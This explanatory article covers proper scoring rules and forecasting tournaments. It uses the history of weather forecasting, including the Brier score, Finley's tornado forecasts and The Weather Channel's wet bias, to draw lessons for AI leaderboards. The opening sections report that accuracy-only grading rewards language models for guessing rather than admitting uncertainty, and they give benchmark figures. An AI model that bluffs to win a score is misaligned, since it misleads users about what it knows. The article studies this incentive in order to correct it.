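# Lessons from forecasting tournaments for AI leaderboards that reward honesty

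## How a scoring rule rewards or punishes honest reporting

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a stated probability or an answer against the outcome. Meteorologists developed such formulas for probability forecasts around 1950, and organisers of forecasting tournaments later adopted them to rank contestants. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly score them by accuracy. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so "I don't know" counts as wrong. The choice of formula can change what a forecaster or model reports.

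*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that if two language models know the same things, but one answers "I don't know" when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will score higher on any test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of a question about a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" is certain to score zero. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes a short proof that abstention (declining to answer) is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being correct,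 whatever the test-taker believes.

OpenAI reports the effect in two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead. The models differ in more than their readiness to guess, so the comparison only illustrates the effect, and the argument depends on the proof.

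Two percentage points matter on leaderboards, which publicly rank AI models by their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) write in *SOTA or Luck?* that organisations use these rankings to choose models, researchers to claim the state of the art, and funders to assess progress. The gaps at the top are small. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, the top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 percentage points. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck alone inflates the leading score there by 0.9 points. If a model guesses on 40 questions in a 500-question test, with a one in ten chance of getting each right, it gains four correct answers on average, or 0.8 points, the same as that median rise.

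### Proper scoring rules and the Brier score

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their real probability, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a worse one. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2004) favor strictly proper rules because they encourage forecasters to assess the odds carefully and report them honestly.

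Misreporting means stating a probability other than the one believed, in order to score or rank better. Its two main forms are hedging, which moves the report toward a safe value such as the long-run average or a rival's forecast, and extremizing, which moves it toward 0 or 1. A tournament organiser may also extremize a pooled forecast after forecasters have reported honestly, but this is not misreporting. Older weather papers use "hedging" for every kind of misreporting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which introduced the best-known proper rule, also uses the word this way.

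The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. Brier's original version sums over all outcome classes, so for a yes/no event it is twice as large and runs from 0 to 2.

The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes only a few lines. Let *p* be the probability a forecaster believes and *q* the one they report. With probability *p* the event happens and the loss is (1 − *q*)². With probability 1 − *p* it does not happen and the loss is *q*². The expected loss is therefore

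*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) gives the same two terms. The forecaster cannot change *p*(1 − *p*), which reflects their uncertainty about the event. The second term, (*q* − *p*)², is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is 0.7. Under the Brier score, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Claiming certainty of rain raises the expected loss by 0.3² = 0.09, to 0.30, and reporting 0.5 raises it by 0.04, to 0.25. A report of 0.65 adds only 0.0025. Any departure from the honest report increases the expected loss, but the increase is so small near the honest value that a modest outside reward can outweigh it.

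The square is essential. Suppose that an organiser scored forecasts by the plain distance between the report and the outcome, the absolute error, which looks just as reasonable. The expected loss is then

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*).

This is a straight line in *q*, so its lowest point is at one end. For a forecaster who believes 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, use this rule as an example of an improper one, because the best report is 0 when the belief is below one half and 1 when it is above. A forecaster who thinks rain is slightly more likely than not would minimize the expected penalty by reporting it as certain. The linear score, which equals the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, has the same flaw, and Gneiting and Raftery reject it despite its intuitive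 appeal.

### The log score near 0 and 1

The other widely used strictly proper rule is the log score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. With belief *p* and report *q*, the expected score is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), and setting the derivative to zero gives *q* = *p*. For a belief of 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of about −0.61. A report of 0.99 lowers it to about −1.39, and a report of 1 lowers it to negative infinity, because the forecaster still believes there is a 30% chance of no rain.

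The two rules part ways over confident errors. The table gives both scores for an event that does happen.

| Probability stated for the event | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | −4.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 0 | 1 | minus infinity |

The Brier and log scores differ most clearly on rare events. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a probability of 0.001 does hardly worse under the Brier score than one who gave it 0.01. Under the log score, the gap between them is as large as the gap between forecasts of 0.1 and 0.01. The expected penalty for misreporting differs in the same way. Under the Brier score, reporting a probability 0.009 away from one's belief carries the same expected penalty whatever the belief. Under the log score, reporting 0.001 when one believes 0.01 carries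 nearly 90 times the expected penalty of an equal shift away from a belief of 0.5. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous.

The choice of scoring rule can decide who wins. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares four agencies' day-ahead forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.184, better than Trinity College Dublin's 0.193. But they came last by the log score, because they gave probability zero to at least one event that occurred, and the log score's penalty for that is infinite. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected that the log rule makes such a mistake "an unforgivable sin".

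Organisers who want to use the log score without infinite penalties usually cap the probabilities. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, kept all forecasts between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the worst log score to about −6.9. But with this cap, a report of one in a million scores the same as one in a thousand.

Their experiment also shows that models trained on different strictly proper rules can learn to use probabilities differently, even though the rules all have the same best report. They trained the same language model to forecast news events five times, using a different rule as the reward each time. On 965 new questions, the model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score (0.1648, against 0.1653 for the log-trained model). The log-trained model's probabilities matched the observed frequencies better, with an average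 gap of 4.3 percentage points against 5.7. The model trained on a third rule, which puts most of its weight on probabilities near one half, had a gap of 9.5 points. The main comparison rests on one training run per rule, so the small differences may be noise. Propriety determines which report is best for a forecaster who already has a belief, but not how well a model in training will learn to form one.

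### What accuracy and calibration leave out

For a yes/no event, accuracy depends only on which side of one half the forecast falls, so Dimitriadis and colleagues class the corresponding rule as proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 gets the best expected score by reporting 0.7, but also by reporting 0.51 or 1. Accuracy therefore rewards giving the best guess but not reporting confidence honestly. On a question with many possible answers, a model maximizes its expected accuracy by giving its best answer, whether its confidence in that answer is 5% or 95%.

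A scoring rule that counts only correct answers penalizes a test-taker for saying "I don't know", because abstaining earns nothing while a guess might be right. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers, so that guessing improves the expected score only above a certain level of confidence.

A leaderboard could instead grade models on calibration, which means that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is worth having, but it does not measure knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Another forecaster who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and is equally well calibrated, is far more useful. The second forecaster also has the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.21. Brier himself warned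 that good agreement between forecasts and frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. Dimitriadis and colleagues split an average score into miscalibration, discrimination (how well the forecasts tell likely cases from unlikely ones) and the uncertainty of the events themselves.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a benchmark of four-choice questions, requires a model to give an answer and the probability that it is right. A model that picks at random and states 25% is calibrated, but its answers show no knowledge. Its expected Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

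A model that has correctly ruled out two of the four options but cannot choose between the others can score worse than the baseline model, which has no information. If it answers with one of the remaining two and honestly states 50%, its expected score is 0.25. It could even get a perfect 0 by picking an option it has ruled out and stating 0%. The rule is strictly proper for the confidence attached to a given answer, but not for the choice of answer. Brier's original version avoids this problem because it uses a probability for each of the four options and sums the squared errors. Under that version, a model with no information scores 0.75 and the half-informed model scores 0.50. A leaderboard that collects only the confidence in one answer therefore has to count correct answers as well.

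### The rule, the prize and the audience

One of three things that can undermine honest reporting is the scoring rule itself. Under absolute error, or under accuracy when abstention is possible, a forecaster who cares only about the expected score does better by misreporting. Fixing this requires changing the scoring formula.

The prize attached to a ranking also affects whether forecasters report honestly. Under a proper rule, honest reporting gives forecasters their best expected score, so it is their best strategy if, for instance, the organiser pays them in proportion to their score. Most contests instead reward only those who finish at the top. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain that forecasters can then often improve their chance of winning by stating more extreme probabilities than they believe, even when the underlying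 rule is strictly proper. They call a contest incentive-compatible if honest reporting is each participant's best strategy, which depends on both the rule and the prize. A leaderboard can create the same problem without paying anyone, because first place brings extra customers and attention.

An audience may also reward something other than the score. A television forecaster may worry more about viewers caught in the rain without an umbrella than about a Brier score that few of them will see. A company that sells a chatbot may find that customers prefer a confident answer to an honest "I don't know". No scoring formula removes this pressure, because it comes from outside the score. An organiser can only try to make the score matter more to the audience.

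One remedy cannot replace another. Forecasters at a weather service that adopts a strictly proper rule are free to report what they believe, as long as nothing else of value depends on the result. A contest with the same rule and a single large prize can still draw exaggerated forecasts. AI leaderboards are exposed to all three problems: most grade abstention as failure, their top places are valuable, and the companies they rank also have users to please.

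## Rain and tornado forecasts in the US weather services

In July 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the national weather service, published the results of a tornado forecasting experiment. Twice a day from March to May, he had classified conditions in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States as favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes. He measured success by the percentage of forecasts that proved correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results in one table.

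| | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Of the 100 times Finley predicted a tornado, he was right 28 times and wrong 72 times, so predicting "no tornado" each time would have given him 44 more correct forecasts.

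Yet Finley could tell higher-risk conditions from lower-risk ones. Tornadoes followed 28% of his "favorable" forecasts and only 0.85% of his "unfavorable" ones, so a tornado was about 33 times as likely after a "favorable" forecast. Accuracy doesn't measure this skill, because forecasting a tornado improves the expected score only when a tornado is more likely than not.

Finley predicted tornadoes about twice as often as they occurred, whereas someone trying to maximize the percentage of correct forecasts would have predicted none. The case shows which forecasts an accuracy score rewards, but not that the score changed Finley's forecasts.

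Within six months Finley's critics had proposed several other measures. Gilbert ignored the easy correct forecasts of no tornado and divided the 28 hits by the 123 occasions when a tornado was forecast or observed, which gives 0.228. He then subtracted the hits expected from random forecasting, about 1.8, from both the 28 and the 123 and got 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (28 of 51) and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions that drew a false alarm (72 of 2,752), which gives 0.523. A forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero on both Gilbert's chance-corrected measure and Peirce's. Meteorologists still use these two measures. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research center, lists them as the Gilbert and Peirce skill scores.

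The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed scoring forecasts by the square of what statisticians now call the correlation between forecast and outcome. Finley's forecasts scored 0.142. Doolittle was also the harshest critic, and wrote in 1888 that Finley had usefully illustrated the "worthlessness of such computations" as the overall percentage correct.

All these measures apply to yes/no forecasts, and Finley had no way to express a 28% risk. If the "favorable" forecasts had stated 28% and the "unfavorable" ones 0.85%, their Brier score would have been 0.0153. That is better than the 0.0179 from stating the overall frequency of 1.8% every time, or the 0.0182 from ruling out a tornado every time. The improvement over the constant 1.8% forecast is 14.2%, the same figure Doolittle got. The calculation favors Finley because nobody knew those frequencies in advance, but it shows how much information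 the yes/no format hid.

### Brier's complaint about "playing the system"

In 1950, meteorologists were still arguing about how to grade forecasts. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wrote that year that forecasters could either ignore the scoring system or issue whatever forecast would score best, which he called "hedging" or "playing the system". The temptation was strong because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to work out the weather. Brier wanted a score that would not influence forecasters in any undesirable way, and thought probability forecasts made one possible. His paper is an account from inside the Bureau and does not count how many forecasters played the system, so it doesn't show how common the practice was.

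Brier illustrated the new score with ten actual rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's original, doubled scale. Someone who couldn't tell one occasion from another could at best have said 30% every time, for a score of 0.42. Someone who relied on a long-run average of 20% would have scored 0.44. The score therefore slightly rewards a forecaster for realizing that the period will be wetter than usual, even without knowing which days will be wet.

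A forecaster who ruled out rain on all ten occasions would have been right 70% of the time but would have had a Brier score of 0.60, far worse than an uninformed forecaster who said 30% every time. Under Brier's score, forecasters with no skill do best by admitting it and stating the long-run average.

Brier wrote that a little experience would convince forecasters that bluffing with zeros and ones would not improve their scores. In an early series of 85 forecasts, it rained on only half of the occasions when the forecaster had given rain a probability of 80% or more. Members of the Bureau's Short Range Forecast Development Section, who tried the score on six-hour rain forecasts, criticized it at first. Brier attributed most of the criticism to misunderstanding, or to disillusionment at how seldom they could predict rain with any confidence.

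### Rain probabilities for the public

In *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, Wilks traces the modern form of rain probability forecasts to a 1920 paper. The Weather Bureau and a private company, the Travelers Weather Service, experimented with these forecasts starting in the 1950s. In 1965 the Bureau made them part of its official forecasts nationwide. The number is the chance of at least 0.01 inch of rain, or the equivalent in snow, at a particular measuring point during the forecast period.

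The Bureau introduced scoring, practice and written advice together. In a June 1965 memo, reprinted in *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs* (Diemer, 1966), George Cressman, the Bureau's director of National Meteorological Services, told regional directors that probability was the most practical language for communicating uncertainty. The Western Region then ran a trial from October 1965 to March 1966. Its 6 forecast centers and 26 local stations made daily rain forecasts that the public did not see. Most of the local stations forecast four times a day, for five periods up to 72 hours ahead. The regional office graded the forecasts with a version of the Brier score and sent the results back each month. From January, another 16 stations practiced by keeping their own records and plotting reliability curves, which compare the stated probabilities with how often it rained.

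The regional office also told the stations to move their probabilities closer to the long-run average as they forecast further ahead, and warned that forecasters usually gave high probabilities too often. In the six-month trial, the local stations' forecasts for the first 36 hours improved on the long-run average by 21%, compared with 14% for the forecast centers that sent them guidance. For 36 to 72 hours ahead, the improvements were 6% and 3%.

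*Verification of Operational Probability of Precipitation Forecasts, April 1966-March 1967* (Dickey, 1967) covers the region's first full year of public forecasts, at 43 stations. Half of the stations beat the long-run average by at least 44% for "today", 18% for "tonight" and 8% for "tomorrow". One station in ten did worse than the long-run average for "tomorrow".

Dickey's graphs let each station see where it stood in the region, much as a leaderboard would. But ranking stations by Brier score alone would have been unfair, because scores were generally worse where it rained more often. Two stations that both scored 0.11 could be on opposite sides of the regional average once Dickey allowed for their rainfall. Dickey therefore recommended comparing each station's score with the typical score for its rain frequency. Percentage improvement over the long-run average also put wet and dry places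 on the same scale.

While the Bureau was running its first public forecasts, meteorologists were working out what a good score should do. Jolliffe, in *Playing the score*, quotes two opposed statements from a 1967 note by Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein on probability forecasts and hedging. The first is that meteorologists should state their true beliefs, and the second, from a 1952 panel discussion, is that a meteorologist whose forecasts are scored should be expected to hedge for the best result. Murphy and Epstein's note also defined strictly proper scores, which remove this conflict. Under these scores, which include Brier's, forecasters who care only about their expected score do best by stating their true beliefs.

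### What the forecasters did

Many forecasters cared about the public's response as well as their score. In May and June 1972 Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler sent a questionnaire to forecasters at the National Weather Service, the Weather Bureau's successor, and 689 of the 1,015 copies came back. Murphy and Winkler (1974) report in *Probability Forecasts* that about half of the forecasters were affected by how they thought the public read the numbers. Some extremized, moving their forecasts toward a definite "rain" or "no rain", and others hedged, moving them toward the long-run average. Both groups did so under a program that used the Brier score. Commercial forecasters, whose rain probabilities Bickel, Floehr and Kim compared with the service's, also have audiences to satisfy.

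The survey records what forecasters said about themselves, not the gap between the probability a forecaster believed on a given day and the one the public heard. Confusion may also have caused some of these gaps. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, note that forecasters often used their own definitions of "precipitation" and of its probability instead of the official ones. In an experiment at the St. Louis office, 14 forecasters estimated the chance of rain at each of five rain gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the area. The chance for the area can't be lower than the chance at any one gauge, but on 59 of 770 occasions the forecaster's estimate for the area was lower than their highest estimate for a single gauge. No scoring rule would have rewarded this mistake. Murphy and Winkler recommended training forecasters in probability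 and running a campaign to explain the forecasts to the public.

The official forecasts were nevertheless well calibrated. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from operational and experimental programs that weather forecasters could state reliable probabilities. Wilks describes the service's rain forecasts as excellently calibrated over many years, and cites Murphy's analysis of about 12,000 forecasts from half a year in 1980. However, good calibration in forecasts pooled nationally does not rule out the shading that forecasters admitted to in 1972. If some forecasters say 70% when they believe 60%, and others say 70% when they believe 80%, it can still rain on about 70% of those days.

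Calibration on one task did not guarantee it on another. In a temperature experiment at the Denver office, two forecasters chose ranges they thought had a 50% or 75% chance of containing the next high or low. The ranges contained it 45% and 73% of the time. Two colleagues assigned probabilities to ranges of a fixed width. They gave the narrower ranges an average probability of 60% and the wider ones 80%, but the temperature fell inside them only 46% and 66% of the time. Each group had only two people, so the difference may come from the forecasters or from the format.

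Forecasters need feedback to correct such errors, and a single day's weather gives very little. Sangster and Manker (1986), in *Some Proposals for Modifying the Probability of Precipitation Program*, note that a forecast of 40% is both right and wrong whether or not it rains, so forecasters need a long record to learn anything. Epstein proposed in 1966 that forecasters use such records for "quality control". Dickey urged all forecasters in the Western Region to compute their own Brier scores and plot their own reliability graphs. Dickey expected this to cure biases such as giving high probabilities too often. It would not help them tell wet days from dry ones. That skill accounted for much more of the Brier score and required better knowledge of the weather.

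It is hard to tell whether the scoring rule made American rain forecasts honest or well calibrated. The Western Region's stations received Brier scores, monthly results, written advice and forecasts from regional centers at about the same time, and no group of stations worked under an improper score for comparison. Diemer judged that nearly all the stations in both trials became proficient, including those that had practiced with reliability curves. This is consistent with feedback causing much of the improvement, but the evidence is weak because there was no control group.

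A laboratory experiment gives better evidence that a score can change behavior. Bessler (1989) selected people who valued rewards in proportion to their size and had them make probability forecasts under an improper scoring rule. Over many rounds they exploited the rule as the theory predicts, although beginners could miss the best strategy at first. An improper score can teach people to misreport, but the experiment does not show that weather forecasters became more honest when they received a proper score.

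### Skill scores and their reference forecasts

Percentage improvement over the long-run average, which the Western Region used to compare its stations, is an example of a skill score. It takes the form

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score) / (reference forecast's Brier score).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who does no better than the reference scores 0. The formula is a harmless change of scale if the organiser fixes the denominator in advance. But the reference forecast is usually scored on the same weather as the forecaster's, so its Brier score also depends on whether it rains. In 1973 Murphy showed that two skill scores then in use were improper for this reason.

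The distortion is largest when the organiser computes a skill score for each forecast separately. Suppose that it rains on 20% of days in the long run and that the reference forecast is always 0.2. Its squared error is 0.64 on a wet day and 0.04 on a dry day. Dividing by these numbers makes an error on a dry day count 16 times as much as an equal error on a wet day. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 0.3 and reports *q* has an expected ratio of

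0.3(1 − *q*)² / 0.64 + 0.7*q*² / 0.04.

This is smallest when *q* is about 0.026, so a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% does best by reporting 3%.

The distortion shrinks if the organiser adds up the errors over many forecasts before dividing one total by the other, because each day's weather then has only a small effect on the denominator. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is 0.3 every day and the days are independent. The best report is about 0.22 with 10 forecasts in the collection and about 0.29 with 100. Murphy also found that the score could encourage a good deal of misreporting when applied to single forecasts, but only a modest amount when applied to collections, which became negligible at around 100 forecasts or more.

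In its trial, the Western Region's office divided a station's Brier score by the Brier score that the long-run average would have earned on the same occasions, which made the trial score slightly improper. A station that forecast four times a day for five periods made about 600 forecasts a month, but many covered the same twelve hours, so there were far fewer independent outcomes. Even so, forecasters would have gained little by reporting probabilities they didn't believe.

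In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson describe a similar problem with another common reference, the frequency of rain during the test itself. A skill score that uses this reference is proper only in the limit of a very large sample. If the organiser instead takes the long-run frequency from earlier data and divides by the Brier score expected from it, the divisor is constant and the skill score stays proper. A leaderboard that reports improvement over a baseline can likewise avoid the problem by fixing the divisor before anyone answers.

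### Competing with automated guidance

By the 1970s forecasters could also compare their forecasts with a computer's. The weather service's computers produced rain probabilities using Model Output Statistics, a method that relates a weather model's output to past weather. Forecasters could consult this guidance before issuing their own forecasts, and Sangster and Manker describe verification systems that reported Brier scores for both.

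Leslie Colin, of the service's Boise office, argues in *How Traditional NWS Verification Encourages “Hedging”, and a Possible Remedy* that this comparison pushes forecasters toward the guidance. If the guidance gives a 50% chance of rain, its squared error is 0.25 whatever happens. A forecaster who says 0% beats it by 0.25 if the day stays dry, but loses by 0.75 if it rains. Colin concludes that a forecaster would be foolish to say 0%, even while strongly believing it to be the most accurate forecast, because the penalty is three times the reward.

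The penalty is larger, but it also ought to be less likely. For a forecaster who is certain that it will stay dry, the expected gain from saying 0% is the full 0.25. For one who believes there is a 10% chance of rain, the expected gain is 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.15. An honest 10% does slightly better, with an expected gain of 0.16, while copying the guidance gains nothing. The general case follows from the formula for the expected Brier score. If the forecaster believes *p*, reports *q*, and the guidance has already said *g*, the expected gain over the guidance is

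(*g* − *p*)² − (*q* − *p*)².

Subtracting a fixed rival's Brier score leaves the rule strictly proper, because the forecaster cannot change the first term and the second is the Brier score's usual penalty for misreporting. Colin's three-to-one penalty deters only forecasters who are less sure than they claim.

Colin's other example raises a better objection. One forecaster says 10% when the guidance says 30%, another says 40% when the guidance says 50%, and it does not rain. The first forecaster has a much better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.16, but beats the guidance by only 0.08, while the second beats it by 0.09 because the second's guidance was less accurate and left more room to improve. Ranking the two by their gains would be misleading if they had faced different guidance, but neither could have raised their own expected gain by misreporting.

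Colin proposes to score forecasters only on their distance from the guidance. They would earn the square of that distance if they moved in the right direction and lose the same amount if they moved in the wrong one. The forecaster who went from 30% to 10% would earn 0.04, and the one who went from 50% to 40% only 0.01, which puts them in the order Colin wanted. But the rule is improper because penalties and rewards are now equal in size.

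The table shows the expected result of four possible reports by a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.6 when the guidance forecast is 0.8.

| Report | Expected Brier gain over guidance | Expected score under Colin's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.32 | −0.128 |
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.04 | −0.008 |
| 0.8 (copying the guidance) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.12 | 0.008 |

An honest forecaster moves down by 0.2, which is the right direction only if it stays dry, so the expected score is 0.4 × 0.04 − 0.6 × 0.04 = −0.008. A forecaster who claims certain rain moves up by 0.2 and expects to gain 0.008. Under the remedy, forecasters therefore expect to lose points for a justified correction to overconfident guidance and to gain points for making it more extreme. In general, they do best by reporting 1 if they think rain is more likely than not and 0 if they think it is less likely, as they would under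 absolute error.

Colin may still be right that forecasters hedge. The algebra assumes that they care only about their average gain, but many people would mind an embarrassing defeat by a computer more than they would enjoy an equally large victory. Suppose that the guidance says 50%, a forecaster believes 20%, and each point lost to the guidance hurts twice as much as a point gained pleases. The forecaster's best report is then about 33%, nearly halfway back to the guidance. The forecaster hedges under the same scoring rule because their goal has changed. An office that publicly counted how often each forecaster lost to the guidance could create similar pressure under any scoring rule.

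Colin gives worked examples but no records of forecasters behaving this way. In the winter of 1985–86, Sangster and Manker ran an experiment in which Sangster made rain forecasts from a newer weather model and compared them with the automated guidance. Some bold departures from the guidance did score better on the plain Brier comparison. On five occasions the guidance said 90% and Sangster said 50%. It rained only once, and Sangster's total squared error was 1.25, against 3.25 for the guidance. But lowering 90% to 70% was a mistake, because it rained on 89% of those occasions.

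Murphy and Winkler's experiment at the Great Falls and Seattle offices in the winter of 1972–73 comes closest to a direct observation of hedging. Fifteen forecasters wrote down a rain probability before looking at the automated guidance and another one afterwards. In Seattle, the guidance gave an average probability of 0.428, while the forecasters' initial average was 0.349. After they saw the guidance, their average rose only to 0.351. Large shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out in that average, and Murphy and Winkler warned that showing the guidance last, after all the other information, probably understated its influence. A forecaster who did move toward the guidance might also have learned something from it. To detect hedging, an experimenter would need to know both what forecasters privately believed after seeing the guidance and what they then told the public.

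## Rain forecasts on The Weather Channel and local television

The National Weather Service gave its forecasters scores and regular feedback, while private broadcasters depend on an audience. The best-known example is The Weather Channel, an American cable network and website whose forecasts had a *wet bias*, meaning they predicted more rain than fell.

Nate Silver, a statistician and writer, made the term famous in 2012 with his book *The Signal and the Noise* and an article in The New York Times Magazine. He wrote that for years, when The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time, and that the company overstated the chance to please viewers. The figure matches published data for same-day forecasts, but the cause is harder to establish.

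### Too much rain at the low end

For *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) recorded the forecasts on the channel's website every day from November 2004 to January 2006. They picked one city in each state, then dropped eight because the nearest weather station was too far away. That left 42 cities and 169,163 forecasts of the chance of rain between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., made zero to nine days ahead.

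The Weather Channel's near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but its lower ones were not. Its most common same-day forecast was 20%, which it issued 4,930 times, and it rained on 5.5% of those occasions. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance of rain was 23.2%, and it rained 18.0% of the time.

The channel also avoided saying 50%. Eight days ahead, it forecast 60% 4,082 times and 50% only 95 times. The channel had no basis for such confidence so far in advance. Whatever probability it gave nine days ahead, it rained between 12% and 32% of the time.

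Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, explain that The Weather Channel avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed users would see this as an admission of ignorance. Yet it rained in only about 22% of the forecast periods they studied, so a 50% forecast means that rain is more than twice as likely as usual. Silver, in a passage from his book that a reader posted on Econlib (2014), writes that commercial forecasters would flip a coin and say 40% or 60% instead. This raises the expected Brier loss by only 0.01, but users can no longer tell whether a 60% forecast means 60% or 50%.

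### Three providers compared by lead time

The 2011 study covers almost 13 million forecasts for 734 weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010. It compares The Weather Channel with the National Weather Service and with CustomWeather, a company that supplies forecasts to media, energy and travel businesses. The table shows the average forecast chance of rain minus the frequency of rain, in percentage points, so a positive number means the forecasts overstated the chance of rain on average. The first figure in each pair is for October to March and the second is for April to September.

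| Days ahead | National Weather Service | The Weather Channel | CustomWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.7 / −3.0 | +3.2 / +0.6 | −3.0 / −6.4 |
| 2 | −3.1 / −4.5 | +1.5 / −0.2 | −0.7 / −1.5 |
| 3 | −5.0 / −6.0 | −2.0 / −2.6 | −0.8 / −1.7 |
| 5 | not compared | −2.8 / −2.9 | −2.2 / −2.2 |
| 7 | not compared | −5.0 / −4.3 | −2.1 / −4.2 |
| 8 | not compared | +2.3 / +2.8 | −1.4 / −3.9 |
| 9 | not compared | +1.6 / +2.2 | −1.0 / −4.1 |

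The Weather Channel's forecasts had a small wet bias on average one or two days ahead and were too dry three to seven days ahead. The National Weather Service's forecasts were too dry throughout. Part of that error comes from how the service displayed its forecasts. Its website left the space blank when the chance of rain was 0%, and usually when it was 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%. If three forecasts in ten were blanks that stood for 10%, counting them as 0% would lower the service's average forecast by three percentage points.

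Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. When The Weather Channel gave a 70% chance of rain one day ahead, it rained 84% of the time, more often than after its 80% forecasts. An earlier version of the comparison, which used one year of data, found that the channel's one-day forecasts of 20% or less were still badly calibrated.

The National Weather Service showed more skill than The Weather Channel, measured as improvement over always forecasting the frequency of rain in the sample. In the colder months its skill scores for one, two and three days ahead were 0.469, 0.409 and 0.329. The Weather Channel's were 0.420, 0.369 and 0.269, and CustomWeather's were 0.438, 0.405 and 0.345. CustomWeather's scores are not strictly comparable because it was forecasting for a full 24 hours instead of 12. Eight and nine days ahead, both companies did worse than someone who always forecast the average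 frequency of rain.

The timing of the forecasts also differed in the western states, where The Weather Channel had to forecast up to three hours further ahead than the National Weather Service. In the Northeast, where the two had the same lead times and forecast periods, the service's skill scores were still 11% to 25% higher in the colder months. Bickel and colleagues concluded that The Weather Channel was adding no skill to forecasts that the government already provided for free.

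### Local television

Local stations may be under more pressure to entertain than The Weather Channel, but there is less evidence about their forecasts. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) covers 14 months of forecasts from three television stations, a newspaper and the National Weather Service in Oklahoma City. Only two of the four media sources gave numerical chances of rain. The others used pictures or phrases such as "kind of crummy", which could not be scored.

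Both sources had a dry bias, and it grew with lead time. One of them forecast a 0% chance of rain on 53% of days at a lead time of one day and on 73% at seven days. Over all lead times, it rained after about 12% of the two sources' 0% forecasts. At seven days, it rained after 20.0% of the other source's 0% forecasts and 18.8% of its 20% forecasts, so rain was no less likely after a 0% forecast than after a 20% forecast. Brooks and colleagues thought that the forecasters might never have checked their own results, or might care more about ratings than about accuracy, but they could not distinguish between these explanations.

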